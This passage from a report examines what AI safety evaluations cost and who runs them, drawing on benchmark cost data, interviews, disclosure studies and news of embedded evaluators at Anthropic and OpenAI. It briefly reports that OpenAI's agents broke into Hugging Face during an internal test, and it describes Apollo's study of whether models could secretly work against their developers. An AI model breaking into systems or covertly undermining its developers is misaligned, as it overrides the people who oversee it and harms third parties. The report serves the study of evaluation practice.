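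The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of running a benchmark by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. The EvalEval compilation gives the range as 2 to 3.5. Across the benchmarks, the shorter versions ranked agents almost as the full ones did. Random selections of the same size sometimes did much worse, and choosing only the hardest tasks did worst. But the rule isn't usable until five to ten agents have been run through the full benchmark, and it takes closer to fifteen for it to be stable.

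Another way to save money is to stop an agent once its success or failure looks certain. Shi and colleagues trained a small program on the records of earlier agents to detect this. It cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% and changed each agent's score by one or two points on average. Testers could also use a shorter list of tasks, but the combined saving would still be far less than a hundredfold.

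All this research tries to preserve the ranking of models, but a small developer usually needs to know how often its own model fails. The maker of an insurance chatbot, for example, wants to know how often the chatbot helps fraudsters. If the chatbot refuses all 440 SORRY-Bench requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.7% of similar requests. If the developer cut the test to four requests, about a hundredth of its length, and the chatbot refused them all, the developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 53%. Ndzomga says the shortened agent benchmarks are unsuitable when testers need to make absolute claims about capability.

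The filter has another drawback for dangerous-capability evaluations, because it removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do. If those tasks include the most dangerous ones, the tester will miss the first model that can do them. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a big jump in capability, which is also when one matters most for safety.

### Who pays for the computing

The cost of an evaluation rises with the number of models tested, so it falls mainly on outsiders who want to compare the leading ones. Running six models through PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000. Groups often pay for runs that others have already paid for. The EvalEval Coalition hopes to reduce this duplication through Every Eval Ever, a common format for sharing results.

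A small developer has to test only its own model, which is usually much cheaper to run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes Inspect Evals, a free collection of more than 70 ready-made tests that AISI created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The paper estimates what three of the tests would cost on three models at 23 April 2025 prices.

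| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science knowledge | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench | Hacking skill | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA, Level 3 | Research with tools | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

GPT-4.5 was a closed model from OpenAI, and the other two have open weights. Running the same Cybench tasks cost 87 times as much on GPT-4.5 as on Llama-3.2-90B. The Llama model is far larger than the models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, so a company whose chatbot runs on a small model might pay even less.

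These prices are well over a year old, and only Cybench tests for a dangerous capability. Still, the cost of computing is probably not why a small developer would run no automated tests at all. Running Cybench once on the Llama model cost $2.26, so 20 repetitions would cost about $45, which even a company with few customers can afford.

Testing has since become cheaper for some evaluators and more expensive for others. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of running three capability benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. An evaluator who always tests the newest model from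 a leading laboratory therefore pays more each year.

A small developer gets the full benefit of falling prices only if it keeps switching to better-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their data, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, and the estimate was so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. Their software engineering data included prices for only 19 models.

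### What stays expensive for a small developer

Staff time soon costs more than tokens. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built their harness, which cut the work to hours. Salaries at METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI companies could lose control of their most advanced agents, give a sense of what a week of specialist time costs. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists three technical staff who earned between about $216,000 and $244,000, or $4,100 to $4,700 a week. That weekly pay is more than a thousand times the price of running Cybench on the Llama model.

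A small company can hire an ordinary engineer for less, but the best evaluators have well-paid alternatives. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR has to compete directly with the leading laboratories for staff. Even a ready-made test needs someone who can tell whether it worked. Volunteers who add tests to Inspect Evals check whether their results come within 5% of the published ones. Abbas and colleagues say larger differences are fairly common because researchers often don't report their exact settings. To save money, the volunteers often run only part of a benchmark, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the questions, so they may miss rare but important cases.

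Elicitation is harder to budget for, since a tester can't pay for more computing and expect better performance. In most of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, telling a model to reason for longer made it less accurate. They also warn that scaffolds can fail without any visible error, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers have to try several scaffolds and settings, and read the records of what went wrong, to find out whether a model could do better. Each new combination requires another full run. One comparison of agent configurations, by the Exgentic project, cost $22,000. A developer can skip most of this work if it only wants to know whether its insurance chatbot refuses harmful requests, but not if it is fine-tuning one of the strongest open-weight models for hacking or biology.

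The EvalEval compilation gives costs for automated benchmarks but not for human red-teaming. Based on METR's salaries, two specialists attacking a model for two weeks would cost roughly $17,000 to $19,000 in pay alone. A small company could ask two of its own employees to try for a day, which would cost far less and might still catch obvious problems.

Writing a new test can cost far more than running it. Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said he would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a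 ten-flaw test would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone wrote any code. These estimates come from someone who sells evaluations, and one AI company told him its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead.

Tests may also need human results for comparison. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skill, draws on 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At METR's rates of pay, this expert time would cost around $60,000.

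Testers have to restrict access to some safety tests because attackers could use the contents, such as a list of zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about) or detailed questions about biological weapons. A small developer can't download such a test along with an ordinary benchmark, and it may have nobody who could safely write one. Governments are in a better position to do this because they can draw on national security staff. AISI's interim director was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and other AISI staff come from the national security community.

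Most small developers can't afford laboratory trials, and cheaper tokens don't reduce the labor or bench time these trials need. If 40 volunteers each spend five days on a task, they use 200 person-days of bench time, and biologists have to supervise them throughout.

### Budgets and access for independent evaluators

Few outside organisations can pay for such work, and those that can vary in how much they disclose about their finances. METR's website listed 25 technical staff in November 2026, not counting its leadership. Neither the page listing them nor METR's *Why donate?* gives an annual budget. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. It relies on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

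Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The £66 million covers research on making AI safer as well as testing. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, but neither The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* nor Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) specifies the period it covers.

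The EvalEval compilation claims that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists all run out of money before they reach technical limits. That is easy to believe of a university group, for which a single $9,500 run is a serious expense, but less convincing for AISI. The $320,000 needed to repeat the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times is about 4% of what METR spent in 2024 and less than 1% of AISI's annual funding. Time and permission probably limit evaluators of this size more than the price of tokens does.

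SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, and some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Researchers often have to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests they can send. Kapoor and colleagues cut their own evaluations from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once. An evaluator can rent the machines, but they help little if the developer's request limit leaves most of them waiting.

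Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with AI companies because the companies give access voluntarily. He thinks this is why testing windows are short and usage is limited. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. The free tokens keep its costs down, but a company that disliked its findings could stop supplying them.

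Some evaluators now want access to models much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before public release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. To help catch this kind of behaviour sooner, companies would have to give evaluators access to unfinished models for months.

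## What interviews and surveys say about small organisations

If a small developer can run a hacking benchmark twenty times for about $45, computing costs are probably not what stops it from testing. Researchers have asked people at smaller organisations what the obstacles are, but more often about testing for bias and general quality than about testing for safety.

### Small firms before large general models

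Early studies of how people build AI drew nearly all their participants from large technology companies and universities. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people who worked elsewhere. Twelve were at start-ups, and the rest included a city government's data analyst and a venture capital investor. Seven of the 17 came from organisations with the fewest resources, which generally had fewer than 15 employees. Hopkins and Booth recruited participants through cold emails, their own contacts and the participants' contacts. Several companies declined, saying they didn't do machine learning.

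Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two models with different faults. Large companies often train several and release the best one, but only the most technology-focused company in the study did this. A pet-care start-up whose data consisted mostly of dog videos couldn't afford to. Each time it collected more videos and retrained its model, performance dropped in ways it couldn't predict, so it added new kinds of data as rarely as possible. This kept the model stable, but adding new kinds of data so rarely can also prolong a released model's biases. The start-up kept old versions of its models and data only because Google had given it free cloud credits. Fraser and colleagues later found that a model's safety can also vary between training runs.

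All the organisations tested their models, but no two did it the same way. Most relied heavily on employees trying hand-picked examples. Some also released trial versions and let users find the mistakes, which is cheaper but reduces trust. Eleven of the 17 people worried about releasing a biased model, yet none described an effective method for measuring fairness.

Five participants thought that a biased model could still be safe because a person would make the final decision. An executive at a healthcare start-up considered its model's blind spots low-risk, since a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might not see this as low-risk. They also cite research in which people deferred to a model's prediction even when they could have done better alone, so leaving the decision to users may reduce risk less than developers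 assume. A publicly traded pet-care company, one of the two best-resourced companies in the study, was working with designers to show users how uncertain its predictions were.

### What changed with large general models

Many small developers now build on a general model that someone else has trained. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026, *Results-Actionability Gap*) interviewed 19 people who develop products this way, at organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most of them used the model through its provider's interface, so they no longer had to pay for several training runs. But they had to test the whole product, which includes the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on and the screen that users see.

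Some of this testing consists of "vibe checks", in which people try a few inputs and judge the answers by feel. Even those who collect more systematic results often can't act on them, which is the "results-actionability gap" of the title. If the insurance chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the fault could lie in the model, the company's instructions or an outdated document that the chatbot retrieved, and a score doesn't show which.

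Van der Maden and colleagues argue that companies need vibe checks because AI systems are unpredictable, and that researchers should help make these checks more systematic instead of trying to replace them. That seems right for qualities like tone, which an employee can judge from a few answers. It is less convincing for rare harms, because a model that refuses 20 harmful requests out of 20 could still fail on more than one in ten.

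For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who reuse existing models and surveyed 86 practitioners. Participants were generally aware of possible failures, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of guidance from policy and regulation, though they also lacked standard benchmarks. Fraser and colleagues could still be right that most people who fine-tune a model don't realise they are making it less safe, because a developer can worry about leaked data or biased answers without knowing that harmless training material can weaken a model's refusals.

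Few surveys appear to focus on safety testing at start-ups or among developers who release open-weight models. Gao and colleagues describe their study as the first of its kind, and it covers a wide range of technical failures. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries about ethics across AI development teams in general. Neither survey was designed to measure what share of small developers test for safety.

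Large companies have some of the same problems. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study by Nahar and colleagues, who conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses from Microsoft teams adding language models to products. Manual testing took up about 77% of the effort, and only 36% reported having proper ways to evaluate their products. Some of the problems small firms describe are therefore probably not caused by their size.

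### What people do with benchmark scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that practitioners give benchmarks a limited role. It drew on interviews with 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy, who used benchmarks to compare models. For researchers, a higher score was often enough to call a model better, but people in product and policy work usually wanted more evidence before relying on a model.

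A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. His experience may not be typical, since Hardy and colleagues marked ten passages in the transcripts where a result had directly settled a decision, 14 where it had influenced one, and two where it had made no difference.

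Interviewees most often complained that public benchmarks don't resemble the work a product has to do. A chief technology officer said that none covered the kind of data his customers cared about, so his company checked its models by hand. A research scientist who builds safety tests said that his company defines safety by its own policy, which public benchmarks don't follow. An engineer asked what anyone should conclude when every model scores between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark, since that could be excellent or unacceptable depending on how well people do. Similarly, a refusal benchmark can show the insurance company which of two chatbots refuses more often, but the company still has to decide how many failures it can accept.

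These habits matter for the economic argument that developers can charge more for a safe chatbot once a test has proved it safe. If customers use scores mainly to rule out models, a developer can lose business by publishing a bad score without gaining much from a good one. Publishing nothing may then be the least risky choice, unless customers also rule out developers that don't publish scores. However, most of the interviews were about performance in general, and customers might treat safety scores differently.

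People who build safety benchmarks may not know whether anyone uses them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark builders between November 2025 and January 2026. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers or start-ups had adopted it. The builders who worked in industry didn't test their own companies' products with published benchmarks, relying instead on red-teaming, records of what users had typed, and user feedback. A twenty-person company would struggle to do the same, because it has few users to learn from and no dedicated red-teamers.

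Four of the five builders had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. The builder who didn't know whether anyone used his benchmark had meant to improve it, but saw little reason to without feedback. So a small developer that downloads a free safety test may well get one that nobody has maintained since publication. The fifth builder gives each of his datasets an expiry date because he expects published questions to end up in training data quickly. He was also the most sceptical about how companies use safety benchmarks, and thought companies often publicise them as part of a PR campaign.

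Five participants are too few to represent the field, and Li and colleagues found them mainly through their own professional network and social media. The participants had built benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in the mental health benchmark, which may explain why a company would prefer a test based on its own rules and users. That reason is weaker for a hacking test, because a program can check whether the attack worked.

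### What a survey of start-ups found

Surveys can be used to check whether better-funded firms tend to behave better, which interviews can't show. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans contacted 3,790 AI start-ups around the world between January and March 2021 and received 225 responses (6%). The firms were about four years old on average and had 36 employees.

In the survey, 58% of firms said they had a set of ethical AI principles. Some said those principles had led them to turn down business (23% of firms), stop using some of their training data (21%) or dismiss an employee (7%). Other questions covered bias training, expert advice, hiring, and diversity in the training data. None of the ethics questions covered whether firms tested their models, so the survey is only indirect evidence about safety evaluation.

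Bessen and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that compares firms while allowing for other differences between them, such as size and location. The table shows how many percentage points more or less likely each kind of firm was to give a particular answer. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Kind of firm | Has ethical principles | Dropped training data because of them | Turned down business because of them |
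|---|---|---|---|
| Works with other technology firms to get data | +23 | +15 | +23 |
| Has had to adapt to GDPR, the European privacy law | +24 | +18 | +8 (unclear) |
| Raised money before 2020 | −6 (unclear) | −7 (unclear) | +13 (unclear) |
| Raised later-stage funding (Series A onwards) | −25 | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's abstract gives a different impression of the effect of money, saying that start-ups with later-stage funding are more likely to have principles. That claim seems to come from one further calculation, in which firms that had both raised money before 2020 and received later-stage funding were more likely to have principles than other firms that had raised money before 2020. But when all the terms in that calculation are added together, firms with both kinds of funding are still about 17 points less likely to have principles than firms with neither.

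Firm size made little difference. In a simple comparison, 75% of firms with more than 50 employees had principles, against 60% of smaller ones. The paper doesn't explain why both figures are higher than the overall 58%. In the regressions, having fewer than 11 employees had no clear effect on any of the answers in the table.

The link with other technology firms is harder to interpret. Large partners may insist on ethical standards to protect themselves, or they may choose start-ups that already have them. Bessen and colleagues discuss ties to large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but they asked start-ups only whether they collaborated with "other technology firms" to get data. The regressions also explain only about 3% of the variation in which firms had principles.

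If large partners do raise standards, they may also gain power over the start-ups that depend on them. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the conference version of the paper, suggests there may be a trade-off between more competition in AI products and more ethical production.

### Lack of money, skill or demand

The interviews are much better at revealing obstacles than at showing how common they are. Hopkins and Booth, van der Maden and colleagues, Hardy and colleagues, and Li and colleagues interviewed a total of 60 people, and all four teams recruited partly through professional networks. People who agree to an hour-long interview about how they test AI probably care about testing more than most, and they may describe their own work generously. Both effects would make small organisations look more careful than they are. The interviews also don't systematically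 compare small and large firms, so they can't show how much a firm's size contributes to a given problem.

Lack of skill is the best-supported explanation for the gap. Seven of the 17 people Hopkins and Booth interviewed complained that it was hard to hire machine-learning staff. In the later interviews, teams had results but couldn't work out what to fix, and developers told Gao and colleagues that they lacked concrete guidance. A ready-made benchmark would help more with choosing a test than with finding the cause of a failure, which even well-staffed companies find difficult.

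Lack of money held back small firms in 2021, mostly by limiting how many models they could train and store. Companies that build on somebody else's model avoid much of that expense. The survey also gives little reason to think that better-funded start-ups behave better. Money may matter more after a test, when a firm has to act on the result. Impink (2024), in *AI Startups and Ethics*, notes that dropping data or turning away customers is costly and that start-ups have no spare resources to absorb the loss. A start-up that can afford a $45 test may not have the money to get through a three-month delay if the result is bad, and that could discourage it from testing at all.

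Lack of demand is the hardest to judge, because the researchers mostly interviewed people who build or study models and seldom the customers who buy them. The indirect evidence suggests that demand for test results is weak. Hopkins and Booth found that teams often use a model's accuracy to satisfy investors, which can lead them to prioritise diverse data less. Only four of the 521 passages that Hardy and colleagues selected from their transcripts were about running a benchmark because a customer had asked for it. A venture capitalist told them that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda" and was a poor guide to whether a young company would succeed.

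The law can also create demand, and here resources do seem to matter. Most of the people Hopkins and Booth asked about GDPR said it had barely affected their work. One large listed company had spent more than six months of engineering time complying, and afterwards understood and handled its data much better. But in the survey by Bessen and colleagues, 63% of start-ups said they had created a position, moved resources or deleted data because of GDPR. Small firms can evidently respond to a legal requirement, although deleting some data takes much less work than building a testing programme.

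## What developers publish about their own testing

Published documents give a broader view than interviews because researchers can score many developers' disclosures on the same scale. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored those of more than 50 developers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. The study, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It covers harms such as bias and hate speech, but not weapons or hacking.

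### How much developers reveal

Reuel and colleagues gathered 186 first-party reports, which developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later. Third parties produced 211 of the later sources. Developers produced the other 37, and in 20 of those they tested other companies' models as well as their own. Sixteen volunteers scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects:

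- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- performance that differs between groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A subject scored 0 if the developer left it out, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand the test. The rules for scoring costs were slightly different. Two volunteers independently scored 390 items and gave the same score to 85% of them.

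First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison puts developers at a disadvantage because a release report scored 0 for every subject it left out, while a third-party source was included only if it contained an evaluation. About two-thirds of the scores for release reports were 0. Without those zeros, the published figures give an average of about 1.7. Developers therefore give less detail than outsiders even when they report something, but roughly half of the gap comes from subjects they never mentioned.

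Half of the release reports had nothing on sensitive content, 67% had nothing on bias and 83% had nothing on privacy. Reuel and colleagues found no developer that openly said it had not run a test, so any of these gaps could mean either that the developer ran no test or that it left out a bad result.

Developers sometimes publish test results after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for it a year and a half later. Late results tend to be more detailed, which probably explains why the first-party average is 0.77, while release reports alone average about 0.56. But many customers will already have chosen a model by the time these results appear.

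Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they need the developer's help to find out how much energy its training used or how much the data labellers earned. The study found no third-party evaluations of the labellers' working conditions.

### Whether larger developers disclose more

The table shows average scores for the release reports of 13 developers. The last column covers only sensitive content, which is the closest of the seven subjects to a refusal test.

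| Developer | Type | Reports | All seven subjects | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Company | 15 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Meta | Company | 8 | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| NeuLab | Academic group | 1 | 1.14 | 3.00 |
| Cohere | Company | 6 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| OpenAI | Company | 17 | 0.74 | 1.29 |
| EleutherAI | Non-profit | 4 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Ai2 | Non-profit | 6 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Anthropic | Company | 9 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
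| Mistral | Company | 11 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Company | 7 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| Nvidia | Company | 2 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| xAI | Company | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tencent | Company | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Size alone doesn't explain this order. Google and Meta are at the top, but Nvidia and Tencent, which are also enormous, are near the bottom. Cohere, which is far smaller than those four, scored 1.00, and the non-profit Ai2 scored higher than Anthropic. Small companies aren't reliably open either, since Rhymes AI and Inception Labs both scored 0. On sensitive content, Z.ai did slightly better than OpenAI and Anthropic.

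Several of these averages come from very few reports, so small differences mean little. The overall average also depends heavily on subjects that have little to do with safety, such as environmental costs, where Meta scored 2.75 and Anthropic scored 0.

Reuel and colleagues' data include none of the smallest developers. They found models through sources such as popular leaderboards and excluded models fine-tuned for a particular use, so they compared very large developers with smaller ones that are already well known. The company with the insurance chatbot wouldn't appear in their data. The closest evidence on companies like that is Chae and colleagues' study of popular models on Hugging Face, which found that safety sections often contained only a general warning.

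The study measured how much developers reported about their testing, not how well they tested, so a developer could earn a 3 by describing a poor test thoroughly or a 0 by keeping an excellent one private. Reuel told NPR in September 2026 that people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

### Why developers leave results out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

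Sensitive content was the subject that developers covered most consistently in the documents. Interviewees said that companies worry about damage to their reputation if a model produces something offensive, and that sensitive content is easier to measure than most of the other subjects.

By contrast, the average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Different developers released models in those two quarters, which could account for some of the fall. But Reuel and colleagues found that individual companies had also become less open over time. Meta, for example, gave strong accounts of bias testing for its early Llama models but only vague ones for its most recent release.

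Developers had reported their environmental impact before, so a lack of methods can't explain the drop. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. In Grossman's model, customers assume the worst about a company that stays silent. These companies don't seem to expect that, perhaps because so many of their competitors are silent too.

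Some of the other reasons are more innocent. Reliable tests for privacy barely exist, and designing new ones is slow. An interviewee from a non-profit said their organisation lacked the research staff for this kind of evaluation. Small organisations probably have that problem more often, but these interviews can't show how much more often, because only one of the ten interviewees was described as working at a start-up. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent smaller organisations. They also warn that stricter reporting rules could burden small developers most unless they get support, and suggest standard templates and public tools to lower the cost.

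### Reporting on dangerous abilities

The results could look quite different for dangerous-capability evaluations, which Reuel and colleagues left out. They read joint evaluations with groups such as AISI and METR but excluded them for covering subjects such as biosecurity. Anthropic's 0.51 therefore includes none of its work on biological weapons or hacking, though such work makes up a large part of the leading laboratories' system cards.

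The gap between large and small developers is probably wider here, because small companies rarely have the specialists these tests need. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because researchers usually start from documents that only leading developers write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, rates companies' written policies for managing the most serious risks, so it cannot rate companies that have none.

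A provider can have a policy and still score low on openness. One provider scored 0% for outside replication of its safeguard tests because its policy didn't mention replication. It scored 25% for sharing results because it planned only to continue publishing "relevant information" and didn't promise to share every result for every model.

Much of the public information about the dangerous abilities of open-weight models comes from AISI and CAISI, whose results are available even if a model's developer publishes nothing. An open-weight developer can also have third parties review its safety work before release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But OpenAI has far more money and staff than most companies that release open weights, so this example doesn't show that a small developer could do the same.

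### Who runs the tests in system cards

Even the largest developers' system cards report mostly the developers' own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, also from ICML 2026, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the same few groups appear in different developers' cards.

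These groups are funded by a small set of charities, companies and governments, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Some developers fund groups that help evaluate them. The study could include only disclosed funding, so it may have missed other such links. A count of evaluations also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as months of expert testing.

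When funding comes from only a few sources, those funders can influence which dangers get tested, and evaluators may hesitate to upset them. Epoch AI's *support us* page shows how close evaluators and funders can be. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which Epoch AI has also tested OpenAI's models, and Google DeepMind paid it for model evaluations. Epoch AI discloses this work, though it may omit contracts under $30,000. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

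*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how much outside testers could see in January 2026. Most had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few also saw the model's written reasoning or some internal documents. Outsiders rarely, if ever, saw the training data or a model's inner workings.

Evaluators also faced practical problems that could spoil a result. Developers sometimes updated a model halfway through an evaluation, or replaced it with a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Many wouldn't rule out training on the test questions, which could contaminate later tests. Most assessments were done once and covered the model rather than the company's safety practices. Evaluators rarely got to retest a model after the developer changed it.

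System cards often leave out how outside testers ran their tests, and sometimes who the testers were. Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party testers without naming them, so readers can't ask them what they found. But outside testers at AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Many in the group work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would gain business if companies adopted the plan. This is a reason for some caution about their recommendations, but it also gives them first-hand knowledge of these testing arrangements.

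### Why little-known models get tested least

Third-party testing is concentrated on well-known models. Reuel and colleagues counted 134 third-party evaluations of sensitive content in Alibaba's models, 127 in Google's and 101 in Anthropic's. They found six for Ai2 and none for AI21 Labs.

A developer's fame seems to matter more than its size. BigScience, the academic collaboration behind the open model BLOOM, had 29 such evaluations for three releases, slightly more per release than Google. BLOOM is an older model, so researchers have had longer to study it.

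Researchers have good reasons to choose famous models. More people use them, more readers care about the results, and earlier studies allow comparison. Each additional model also costs money to test. Reuel and colleagues think popularity is the main explanation, although their search favoured well-known models and probably exaggerated the pattern somewhat. One interviewee said that some parts of the world have fewer resources for evaluation, so models from those places may get even less attention.

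A model's popularity is a sensible guide to harms that grow with the number of users. A biased model with a hundred million users will probably treat more people unfairly than one with a thousand. Popularity is a worse guide to deliberate misuse, because a fraudster needs only one model that will help and can search for one with weak safeguards.

Some programmes have tried to include smaller developers. In February 2025 the data company Scale AI announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company promised that "model builders of all sizes" could volunteer for testing and choose whether to share the results with governments. It gave mathematics, reasoning and coding as example subjects, so a small developer that signed up might have learned little about whether its model was dangerous.

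### Evaluators inside the largest laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Such evaluators work inside a company for months and can watch training and question staff instead of testing only a finished model. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

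Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, an existing business partner. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

METR's arrangement followed in October. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the step but said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Six people is a large commitment for an organisation of METR's size.

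OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In October it had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

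In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The November agreements give each evaluator only the access its project requires. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen that access.

METR is now working inside both companies, and neither pledge helps the thousands of developers that build on other people's models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation already depends on the goodwill of a few rich companies. It warns that embedding evaluators in those companies could narrow the purpose of evaluation to what the companies need, and says evaluators should serve the public and organisations across the economy.

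Brundage and colleagues give good reasons for concentrating on the largest laboratories anyway. The newest and most capable models pose the least understood risks. Many other companies build on these models, so one improvement can make thousands of products safer. What auditors learn from them can also help protect weaker models that later develop the same abilities. They also argue that an audit of a company like the insurance chatbot's maker wouldn't be fully credible unless someone had audited the underlying model too.

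This argument supports testing the most capable models first, which isn't quite the same as testing the largest companies' models first. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as one no more than a year behind the best. The leading open-weight models are a few months behind, so they qualify. But Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models because open ones need different auditing methods.

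The benefits for other companies' products also depend on what those companies do with the model. Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, and an audit of the original model wouldn't catch that. Brundage and colleagues accept that products in high-risk settings need their own assessments, and they warn that if only some companies submit to audits, the public remains exposed to risks from the companies with the weakest practices.

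## How shared benchmarks and testbeds work

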